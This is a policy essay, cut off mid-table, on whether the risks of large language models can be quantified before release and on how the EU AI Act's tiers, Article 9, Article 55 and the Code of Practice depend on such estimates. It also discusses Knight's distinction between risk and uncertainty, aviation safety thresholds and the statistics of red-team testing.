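# Whether the Risks of Language Models Can Be Quantified Before Release, and What This Means for Risk-Based Regulation

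## What it means to quantify a language model's risk in advance

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots, coding assistants and many other products run on such models. Several laws, including the European Union's AI Act, set the duties of the company that develops a model (the provider) according to the risk the system poses. Under these laws, providers are expected to judge that risk *ex ante*, before release and before any harm occurs. The legal scholar Robert Diab argues that such laws presuppose that risk can be measured, and that nobody can measure it for language models. The strength of his argument depends on what counts as measuring. A provider that grades a risk as "moderate" has assessed it in advance, but has not calculated a numerical failure rate, such as one in a billion, as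 an aircraft maker might.

### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers train a language model rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They feed an enormous number of examples to a network of simple connected units, and when the network gets one wrong, the training procedure slightly changes the strengths of the connections, which are the model's weights. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). In post-training, developers show the model curated examples and reward the outputs that people prefer, testing and retraining it until they are satisfied with the results. The finished model is a huge collection of numbers, and nobody can simply read off from them how the model will respond to a given request. Its response to the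 same request can also vary, because a model normally picks each word by a weighted random draw.

Before release, providers run evaluations, which are systematic tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. They also hire people to search for inputs that make it behave badly, which is called red-teaming. Providers can release a model in two main ways. They can keep it on their own computers and let customers use it through a website or a programming interface, or they can publish the weights for anyone to download. Either way, providers watch how people use the model after release and update it.

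A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing or assisting harm. It can be trained into the model, such as a habit of refusing certain requests, or added around it, such as a filter that blocks dangerous inputs or outputs. Because each safeguard sometimes fails, developers combine them across training, deployment and later monitoring, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

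### Risk, and whose risk

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines it so. Engineers usually split the probability in two, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do for AI:

*risk = frequency of the triggering event × probability that the chain of events runs to its end × harm if it does*

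In a hypothetical example, a shop's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month about refunds and gets one in 500 wrong, which makes 200 triggering events. One in ten customers who get a wrong answer acts on it and loses money, 50 dollars on average. The risk is 200 × 0.1 × 50, or 1,000 dollars a month. The shop can get every number in this calculation from its records, by counting the wrong answers in its logs and the losses in its complaints.

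The same formula gives different results depending on whether the assessor measures inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguards, or residual risk, which is what remains after all of them. The AI Act is concerned with residual risk, which is hard to estimate because a small error about the safeguards can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose people send a model 1,000 requests a month for help with some crime, and the safeguards are estimated to stop 99 per cent of them, so that ten get through. If the safeguards actually stop 98 per cent, twenty get through, and the residual risk is twice the estimate. The more effective the safeguards are, the more an error of one percentage point matters.

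A model's risk also differs from that of one product built on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The shop with the refund bot knows roughly who will write to it and about what. The provider of the underlying model has to consider every product that anyone might build with it, including ones nobody has devised yet, as well as extra software that lets the model plan and use tools. If the provider has published the weights, it also has to consider people who run the model without the provider's filters. A sound estimate of the refund bot's risk is therefore little help in estimating the model's risk.

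### Risk, uncertainty and the unimagined

The standard account of when a probability can be measured comes from the American economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. A fire insurer doesn't know whether a particular house will burn this year, but knows roughly what share of similar houses will. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists because the situation is nearly unique. His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, who has no large set of identical decisions from which to calculate the odds.

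Summaries of Knight often omit two of his points. The first is that people assign probabilities even to unique cases. In his example, a manufacturer estimates an outcome, then estimates how far to trust that estimate, and acts on both. An expert's ability to give a probability therefore does not show that the risk is measurable. The second is that Knight thought measurable risk and uncertainty differ in degree. No two houses are exactly alike, and hardly any decision is completely unlike all others. This matters for language models because a single model can produce both an everyday error with millions of precedents and a disaster with none.

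The AI Act uses "risk" more broadly than Knight does. A harm has some probability and severity whether or not anybody knows them, so an unmeasurable danger can still be a risk in the Act's sense. Uncertainty then means not knowing the possible harms, or their probabilities, well enough to give a defensible number. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (Goanta, Aletras and colleagues, 2023) cites a definition close to this one, and another that defines uncertainty as the accuracy with which someone can assess a risk. The second is more useful to regulators, because accuracy comes in degrees and an assessor can report it next to the estimate. The paper also explains that policymakers want a figure because without one it is hard to say how much spending on reducing a risk is proportionate to it.

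Both definitions assume that somebody has thought of the harm. Knight allowed for events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies a later term for this condition, "radical uncertainty", to the most advanced AI. Under Knightian uncertainty, an assessor can list the possible events but does not know their probabilities, whereas under radical uncertainty the list is also incomplete. A total risk computed from an incomplete list is too low by an unknown amount, however carefully the assessor estimates each listed event.

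Rare events raise a separate problem, even when they are well defined. Weinberg (1972), in *Science and trans-science*, coined the term "trans-science" for questions of fact that can be put to science but that science cannot answer. One example was whether a small dose of radiation, 150 millirems, raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent, as extrapolation from high doses suggests. Testing this directly at the usual 95 per cent confidence would need about eight billion mice. Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers calculate it by drawing up a tree of component failures and multiplying known failure rates along the branches, and they might arrive at one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such results because nobody can prove that the tree contains every way of failing, and nobody can check the answer by running 1,000 reactors for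 10,000 years. At the calculated rate, even that experiment would produce only one accident on average, with a better than one-in-three chance of producing none.

Weinberg also called two other kinds of question trans-scientific, and both bear on AI. Science cannot predict with much precision what a particular individual will do, and misuse of a model starts with a particular individual. Science also cannot settle what is worth having and what to give up for it, because that depends on values. A reply in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The objection seems right, and the same distinction applies to the unknowns about language models. Research may improve our knowledge of how a model works inside, but it will not produce an experiment that measures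 how often terrorists succeed.

### Five things "quantified" can mean

People who disagree about whether anyone can quantify a model's risk often have different kinds of result in mind. The table shows five ways to express the refund bot's risk, using invented figures.

| Sense | Example | What a decision-maker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | The bot will cost customers about $1,000 a month | Weigh the cost against the benefit, or against the price of a fix |
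| Probability distribution | The monthly loss has a 90% chance of falling between $400 and $3,000, and a 1% chance of exceeding $20,000 | Prepare for bad months and choose a safety margin |
| Upper bound | With 95% confidence, the bot gets at most one answer in 200 wrong | Pass or fail the bot against a limit fixed beforehand |
| Ranking | The bot errs less often than last year's version | Choose between versions, or decide what to fix first |
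| Verbal grade | The risk is "moderate" | Apply whatever duties a rule attaches to that word |

A point estimate of risk doesn't show how much losses could vary. Suppose one hazard costs a million dollars every year, while another costs nothing in 999 years out of a thousand and a billion dollars in the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of a million dollars a year, but no sensible regulator would treat them alike. This is one reason Murray and colleagues ask their experts for a most likely value and a range for each term, then combine the answers by simulation into a spread of possible outcomes. The spread reflects the experts' uncertainty, but it can't correct for a step that all of them left out.

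An upper bound on a system's failure rate can be far above the true rate and still show that the system is within the acceptable limit, as long as the bound itself is below that limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) builds a certification scheme on this idea. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold. A statistical tool then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate over that range. Separating these steps is useful because the first is a value judgment, of the sort Weinberg thought science could not make, and only the second is a measurement. However, the certificate covers only random disturbances within the stated range of inputs, not deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks.

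Rankings are the easiest to obtain and to misuse. Many AI companies think in terms of marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline such as the models already on the market. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that when baselines shift, absolute risk can rise undetected. If each release is 10 per cent riskier than the one before, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was.

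Verbal grades vary most in usefulness. In aviation they have fixed meanings, so someone who disputes a grade knows what to dispute. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance on the design of large aircraft, a "remote" failure has a probability of between about one in 100,000 and one in ten million per flight hour. A forecast that a model will "significantly" increase cybercrime uses a word with no fixed meaning. Murray and colleagues point out that such a forecast is much harder to prove wrong than one of a tenfold increase in damage, which the following year's losses could refute. Numbers are not enough by themselves either. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that a threshold means something only if a decision depends on whether it is crossed.

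### Three cases

The best-known number in this debate comes from aviation, where a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. Levy and Perl take this limit as proof that quantitative safety thresholds are possible for very complex systems.

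Numerical limits on risk can be set in advance, but aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to only one type of catastrophic failure at a time. The FAA traces the figure to the 1960s, when the British authorities certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a target of one in ten million for all system failures together. Checking that total against every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred types of catastrophic failure and divided the target by a hundred. The limit therefore rests on a round guess about the number of failure types, and the FAA says that its numbers are not goals for the accident rate.

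Manufacturers calculate these failure rates instead of testing for a billion hours. If two parts fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation is wrong if a single cause can disable both parts, so engineers look for such causes separately. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. For certain cabin safety equipment, the agency requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of a numerical probability, because emergency evacuations happen in too many different ways for anyone to determine the probabilities. Weinberg's complaint about unlisted failures applies to aircraft as much as to reactors. Aviation addresses it by combining a calculated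 bound with design rules, and by relying on several decades of service in which the combination has worked.

Everyday chatbot errors are near the other end of Knight's scale. Models sometimes present false information as fact, which is known as hallucination. Before release, a provider can put thousands of typical questions to a model and count the false answers, then check the estimate against real conversations within days. This risk can be quantified in all five senses. It can also be compared over time. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* lists hallucinations among the failures that have become less common. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the test questions match the ones users later ask. Severity is also harder to estimate than frequency. A wrong refund costs 50 dollars, but a wrong drug dose may kill someone,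 so a provider can know the error rate very well and still have a poor estimate of the worst losses.

In the third case, which has never happened, someone with little training uses a model to make and release a dangerous pathogen, and thousands of people die. Every term of the formula is hard to estimate here. The number of people who would try in a given year depends on the decisions of individuals. The chance that an attempt gets through every step depends on a model that did not exist when the relevant past events took place. The number of deaths could be a handful or millions. If experts can narrow each of the three terms only to a tenfold range, the highest estimate of the risk is a thousand times the lowest, and the range for deaths is probably wider than tenfold.

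Historical data can quantify risk in one of the five senses. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on their frequency. But the models available in those years were less capable, so in Knight's terms the group of instances has changed. Applying the bound to a new model assumes that the model makes no difference, which is what the assessor wants to find out.

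Providers can still rank their models by how much each one helps with dangerous tasks in tests, and grade the results, which is mostly what they do. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers of the most advanced models usually express their criteria for accepting risk as capability thresholds, levels of measured ability that trigger added safeguards. Such a threshold stands in for a probability and a severity that nobody has stated. A test can show that a new model is better at laboratory planning than the last one, but it does not measure how many people would misuse that ability or how far they would get.

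## Whether risk-based law presupposes measurable risk

Robert Diab first posted his argument in January 2024, when the EU's AI Act and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act were both still bills. The *University of British Columbia Law Review* published it in 2025. Diab (2024), in *Too Dangerous to Deploy?*, reasons in roughly these steps:

1. The two bills address the harm AI systems may do by obliging providers to identify and mitigate risk, and by making them liable, under civil or criminal law, if they fail to do so and harm results.
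2. Both bills assume that somebody can quantify in advance, to a reasonable degree, the nature and extent of the risk a system poses.
3. There is evidence that casts doubt on whether providers or auditors can do this for language models. Providers can reduce the risk to some degree, but what remains is substantial and hard to quantify.
4. This may stay true for the foreseeable future, because people keep finding new ways to jailbreak models and because interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, has limits.
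5. These facts complicate any attempt to regulate language models through risk mitigation.
6. They nevertheless support regulating now, rather than waiting for a clearer view of the risk.

Diab writes of quantifying risk "to a reasonable degree" and of evidence that "raises doubt", so the argument doesn't depend on the law requiring anything like aviation's one-in-a-billion standard, or on proof that measurement is impossible.

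The final step rests on the idea that waiting to legislate is worthwhile only if it brings information, though people who stress how little anyone knows about a danger often want more research first. If the risk stays hard to quantify for years, a legislature that waits will learn little, and the public will bear the risk in the meantime. This reasoning assumes that the remaining risk is substantial, which is already a rough estimate of its size. Lawmakers can make that estimate without being able to quantify the risk, just as a hiker can see that a river is too deep to wade without knowing its depth. But this creates a difficulty for the argument, because if rough knowledge is good enough to justify passing a law, it may also be good enough for complying with one.

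Whether the bills assume quantifiable risk depends on their texts. Since Diab wrote, the EU has adopted its bill, in 2024, and amended it, in 2026. The Canadian bill never passed.

### The tiers are lists

*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) describes the Act as built on Europe's product-safety regime and as governing AI systems by assigning them to risk tiers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The Act bans practices in the top tier, regulates high-risk systems closely, mostly requires transparency in the limited tier, and leaves the rest largely unregulated.

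Under the EU AI Act, a provider finds its system's risk tier by checking lists of uses. Social scoring is banned. Software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan is high-risk, as are the safety components of some products, such as AI used in robot-assisted surgery. The maker of a CV sorter doesn't have to estimate how many applicants it will wrong, or how badly, to know that the high-risk rules apply, because legislators have already decided this for the whole category.

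Some legal scholars object that the legislators did not measure any risks themselves, and that the tiers are a political compromise and largely arbitrary. The evidence for this is fairly good. The Act lists the banned practices but has no criteria for when a risk becomes unacceptable. It does have criteria for adding uses to the high-risk list, but no official document explains how the original entries met them. The Commission relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers, and admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council (representing the member states' governments) proposed further bans and high-risk areas with little or no justification.

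The 2026 amendments added a ninth ban, which fits the same pattern. It covers systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. A probability estimate seems unlikely to have strengthened the case for it.

"Largely arbitrary" seems too strong, however. People can tell that a faulty loan decision is usually worse than a faulty film recommendation without measuring either, and a list based on such judgments can be sensible. But the critics are right that the tiers don't record measured risk. This counts against Diab's second premise, at least for the sorting of systems into tiers, because that sorting doesn't depend on anyone being able to quantify risk.

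The lists leave room for risk estimates in one place. Not every system used in a listed sector counts as high-risk, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under Article 6 of the Act, a provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider has an interest in the result, and if it can also choose the method, it can choose one that puts its system in a lower tier. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a paper on how to quantify risk under the Act, calls this danger "risk hacking".

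### Acceptable residual risk under Article 9

The definition of risk in Article 3(2) does not require anyone to calculate anything. It does not specify how to combine probability and severity, or that either has to be a number. It is Article 9 that requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management system throughout the product's life.

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider then estimates and evaluates the risks that may arise in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. It adds what it learns from monitoring after release, and adopts measures against the risks it has found. These measures must leave the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk at a level that "is judged to be acceptable".

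Article 9 therefore requires an estimate of risk, but it is vague about what sort. The phrase "is judged" does not specify who judges, though in practice it is first of all the provider. The article gives no figure for acceptable risk and no formula for calculating one. The requirement to judge the *overall* residual risk is particularly demanding. For example, a hiring tool might leak applicants' medical details and unfairly reject disabled applicants. Each risk is hard to judge separately. To judge them together, the provider has to decide how many leaks are as bad as one unfair rejection, or else declare the total acceptable without adding the risks up.

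The EU's Medical Device Regulation gives manufacturers more help than the AI Act gives providers, because it lets them justify a risk by showing that the device's benefits outweigh it. Article 9 of the AI Act never mentions benefits, and critics say this leaves it unclear whether a provider may count them. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, uses the principles of precaution and proportionality to explain the Act's pre-release controls on providers. Those principles can guide a judgment without providing a number.

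Two provisions narrow the risks that a provider must judge acceptable. The Commission's original proposal applied the acceptability test to "any" residual risk from a hazard, whereas the final text applies it to the "relevant" residual risk. Article 9(3) also limits the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. On a literal reading, a danger that none of these measures could reduce falls outside the duty. This makes compliance easier to establish, but the risk that the provider judges acceptable may be smaller than the risk the public faces.

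The Act's most numerical language is in Article 9(8), which requires the provider to test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Suppose the maker of a CV sorter decides in advance that the tool may wrongly reject at most 5 per cent of qualified applicants. The maker then runs it on 2,000 old applications from people whom experts consider qualified. If it rejects 60 of them, or 3 per cent, it passes. This is measurement in a full sense, and the statistics behind such limits are well understood. But the threshold limits only how often the tool makes errors, and risk also includes how much harm each error does. The tool could pass at 3 per cent even if most of the people it wrongly rejected belonged to one ethnic group.

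Article 9 also covers a language model only when the model is part of a listed product, such as a CV sorter, because it binds the providers of high-risk *systems*. The product's provider can at least describe who will use it and for what. Diab's worry is greatest for the underlying model, which the Act regulates separately.

Article 9 also does not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed uses, such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

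One reason for the delay is that technical standards for high-risk systems were late. European standards bodies were supposed to write them, and a provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that these bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The EU therefore enacted the duty to judge residual risk before anyone had agreed on how to do it. This doesn't prove that acceptable risk is impossible to specify, since standards can be late for many reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the amendments were more cosmetic than real and that the EU had only given itself more time.

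### From computing power to systemic risk

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for language models. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many products. As a result, the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the Parliament's briefing describes.

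The strictest duties in that chapter fall on models "with systemic risk". Nobody has to estimate a risk to apply this label. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

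A provider can work out this number before training starts. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text would need

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is just under the limit. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just over. Few measurements in AI regulation are as easy to make in advance as this one, but it measures neither the probability of any harm nor its severity. The legislators assumed that more computation brings more capability and that more capability brings more risk. They say the second part openly in the Act's preamble, where Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* page reproduces, states that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. The same recital concedes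 that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

The link between computation and capability is already weakening. The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice for these models warned in 2025 that the limit had covered a handful of models when the Act passed but might cover hundreds within a few years. They had written their rules on the assumption that only five to fifteen providers would be subject to them. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider above the limit can contest the label, but only on the basis of what the model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. The Commission can also designate a model because of its reach, which is another count. Under an annex that Mishcon de Reya sets out, a model is presumed to have a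 high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

The definitions also make the label relative, because high-impact capabilities are defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Taken literally, this means that a model could stop being classified as a systemic risk because its competitors had overtaken it, even though it was no safer than before.

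Once a model has the label, Article 55 applies. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page lists four duties:

- evaluating the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming
- assessing and mitigating possible systemic risks at EU level
- tracking and reporting serious incidents
- protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

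A provider can carry out the testing, reporting and protection that Article 55 requires without estimating any risk, although an estimate would help it decide where to concentrate its effort. Only the duty to assess and mitigate risk needs an estimate, and Article 55 doesn't specify what form the estimate should take. Article 55 also has no counterpart to Article 9's acceptability test, and doesn't state how low a systemic risk has to be before the provider may release the model.

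These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For language models, the part of the Act now in operation is the part that relies least on the idea of an acceptable risk, although a voluntary document reintroduces that idea.

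### Whether "moderate" is a measurement

The *Code of Practice* (2025) is a set of commitments that providers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts, in working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, drafted its chapter on safety and security. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance, and a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. But the Commission had not requested any formal standard for general-purpose models by October 2026, so the Code is the most detailed account of what Article 55 involves.

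Under Measure 3.4, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but this need not be the kind of estimate Diab doubts anyone can make. It may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and the examples range from percentages multiplied by euros of damage to a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". Writing that an attack is "unlikely" and its impact "high" would be an acceptable format.

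Diab's argument has a problem whether or not a grade of "moderate" counts as quantifying a risk to a reasonable degree. If it does, the law assumes only something that providers can plainly do, since anyone can write down a grade, and the doubts about measurement no longer seem to matter. If it doesn't, the second premise is false of the Code, because signatories can comply without quantifying anything.

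Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, it has to give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a detailed justification of that conclusion and the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would fail. A risk grade can support such a decision only if a "moderate" risk differs from a "high" one in some way that evidence could reveal, and the provider is right more often than chance. So the Code presupposes that providers can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones with some reliability, even though it doesn't presuppose a number, and Diab's doubts apply to that ability too.

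Under Measure 4.1, signatories set the limit for each systemic risk by defining tiers. The tiers must be "measurable" and defined in terms of what the model can do, although signatories may add other metrics. At least one tier must be above the model's present level. Signatories must use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. For any other systemic risk, they can use different criteria if tiers don't suit it.

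The Code requires the tier to be measurable. Because capabilities define the tier, a provider can meet this requirement with a test score, while the risk itself may remain a matter of judgment. This is a sensible compromise because capabilities are what testers can measure, but it relies heavily on the provider's required explanation of why staying below a certain score keeps the risk acceptable.

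Numbers are needed again to set the safety margin, the extra distance that signatories must keep from the limit to allow for errors. Suppose a provider decides that added safeguards become necessary at a score of 60 per cent on a test of laboratory planning. Its new model scores 48, which leaves a margin of 12 points. A month after release, somebody finds a better way of prompting the model, and the score rises by 15 points to 63. To set a large enough margin, the provider would have needed to know roughly how much such discoveries usually raise scores. The Code allows for this problem by telling signatories to consider whether tests have failed to bring out a model's full ability, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

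A margin's reliability depends on how well the provider knows its own likely error. Frank Knight's manufacturer made this kind of judgment in his second estimate, when he considered how far to trust his first. The provider's estimate of its error doesn't have to be precise, but without one it can't say whether 12 points is cautious or reckless. The Code also requires the margin to allow for people getting around the safeguards. Diab's argument is strongest on the question of how much to allow for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, which the Code gives no method for answering.

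The Code does let some signatories avoid much of the work by comparing their model with a "safe reference model". If the model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, opens up no materially different route to harm, and gives no other reason to suspect a material increase in risk, the signatory can treat it as similarly safe. This requires only ranking the two models. However, a model can qualify as a reference if it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, provided that the signatory knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The comparison may therefore rest on a model whose risk nobody ever formally assessed, with the absence of known problems taking the place of an estimate.

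### Harms to rights

Both Article 9 and the definition of systemic risk cover harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. This harm is hard to measure because, as *Operationalizing 'Risk'* describes, the word "risk" implies a quantity, while rights call for a qualitative view. This obstacle is different from the ones Diab names, and better knowledge of jailbreaks or of a model's internals would not remove it.

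Some critics of the Act go further and argue that conduct either violates a right or doesn't, with no degrees in between. Violations may differ in scale and in how much the violator is to blame, but on this view those differences don't justify ranking violations from trivial to serious, let alone trading them against one another. The critics also argue that risk analysis usually measures effects on society as a whole or on the average citizen, so a good overall result can hide a grave wrong to one person.

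Suppose the CV-sorting tool rejects 30 per cent of qualified men and 36 per cent of qualified women. If 5,000 qualified women apply, about 300 of them lose out because the tool treats women worse than men. An auditor with good records can measure this. The frequency of harm to rights is often countable, so the claim that such harm "can't be quantified" is too broad. The difficulty lies in deciding whether the residual risk is acceptable, as Article 9 requires. A statistician can report that a new version brings the 300 down to 40, but statistics can't settle whether 40 is acceptable. A lawyer who sees discrimination as simply forbidden will say that the right number is zero. Yet a provider that can't get to zero must either withdraw the tool or accept some number of violations.

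Judges routinely treat some violations of rights as graver than others when they set compensation, without using a formula. Their judgments are closer to verbal grades than to measurements, but they are not arbitrary, so the critics' argument is weaker in this respect than it seems. The argument still holds against a single figure for the "overall residual risk" of a system that threatens both safety and rights, because that figure would conceal a choice about values. Signatories to the Code can avoid the worst of this problem because they don't have to define measurable tiers for rights risks outside the four named risks, but Article 9 has no such exception.

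### Canada's bill

Diab's other example was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27. Hearn and Young (2022), in *Table comparing Canada's proposed AIDA to EU's proposed AI Act*, list its two purposes as establishing common requirements across Canada for designing, developing and using AI systems, and prohibiting conduct that may result in serious harm. The proposed Act's main requirements covered "high-impact" systems. RBC Borealis' *Respect AI*, written while the bill was pending, placed the Act between stricter and looser approaches, and noted that it was less prescriptive than the EU's draft and left much for later regulations to define.

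This makes the premise about quantifiable risk hard to test against the Canadian text. The government might have defined "high-impact" with a list of uses, as the EU did, in which case nobody would have had to measure risk to know whether the law applied. Or it might have used a standard that each provider had to apply to its own system. Diab's argument is stronger for the bill's duty to identify and mitigate risks, which a provider can hardly perform without some idea of which risks are large. Liability after a harm depends less on measuring risk beforehand, because a court knows what harm occurred and can ask whether the provider took the steps it should have taken, even if nobody could have put a probability on the harm.

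The bill lapsed in 2025 when Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session and the government bills still before it. *Shaping the Future of AI and Regulation* (2025), from the Canadian AI research consortium IVADO, describes the country's efforts as stalled since then. Canada still has no comprehensive AI statute. *Finding the balance*, from the law firm Osler, treats the country's approach as an open choice and recommends rules based on harm. A commentary in Just Security objects to judging Canada by the missing statute, because a government can exercise considerable power over AI without one. The more revealing question, it argues, is whether law constrains that power or officials use it informally and at their own discretion.

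Diab has since written about a narrower proposal in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, which argues for bringing more mental-health and police expertise into the protocols for detecting harm, and against imposing duties on companies without the guidance they need to carry them out. The complaint resembles the earlier one, because a company that must report dangerous users has to be able to recognise them, just as a provider that must limit its risk to an acceptable level has to be able to recognise that level.

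### Which duties depend on measurement

*Certified Safe*, a 2024 paper on certifying advanced AI, makes a more general objection to Diab's second premise. It argues that nobody has shown that a regulator needs to quantify risk in order to certify a model. The aviation rules for cabin safety equipment support this objection, since they require design features or demonstrations instead of a probability. Much of the AI Act works in a similar way. Aviation regulators, however, could do without a probability because they had decades of experience of which features keep passengers alive. A regulator of language models who doesn't require one needs some other reason to believe that the required safeguards are enough.

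The provisions differ a good deal in how much they ask for.

| Provision | What settles the matter | Is an estimate of risk needed? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | The legislature's list | No | February 2025; the ninth ban, December 2026 |
| High-risk classification | Lists of products and uses | Only to claim an exemption | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 9(5), acceptable residual risk | A judgment, first made by the provider | Yes, in no prescribed form | December 2027 or August 2028 |
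| Article 9(8), testing | Results against limits set beforehand | No, an error rate is enough | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 51, systemic-risk label | A compute count, capabilities or designation | No | August 2025 |
| Article 55, testing, incident reports and security | Whether the provider has done the work | No | August 2025, enforced since August 2026 |
| Article 55, assessing and mitigating systemic risk | The provider's assessment | Yes, in no prescribed form | August 2025, enforced since August 2026 |
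| Code, Measure 3.4 | A number, a range or a grade | Yes, but a grade is enough | Voluntary |
| Code, Measure 4.1 | A capability tier and a safety margin | Yes, including the likely error | Voluntary |

Diab's second premise is therefore wrong about how the EU decides which rules apply to a model or system, but largely right about how a provider decides that the residual risk is low enough for release. For that decision, the law requires a provider to be able to tell whether its model's risk is above or below the acceptable level, and roughly how wrong that judgment might be, but it doesn't require a numerical probability. If providers can't judge the risk of language models this way, they can still meet every duty in the table that depends on a list, a count or a completed task, but they will have little evidence for their statements that the residual risk is acceptable.

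## What testing can show about rare failures

The most direct way to learn how often a model fails is to run it many times and count the failures. The count can put a defensible upper bound on the failure rate, which is one of the five senses of "quantified". The lowest possible bound depends mainly on the number of tests, and a tester can calculate it before running any.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives an unacceptable answer with probability *p* each time somebody queries it, and a tester runs *n* independent queries. The chance that a single query goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If all of them do go well, the tester can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, every value of *p* that would have made such a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value that survives is the solution of

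(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to language models. The table shows what the rule implies for a model that answers a billion queries a day.

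| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day if the true rate is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
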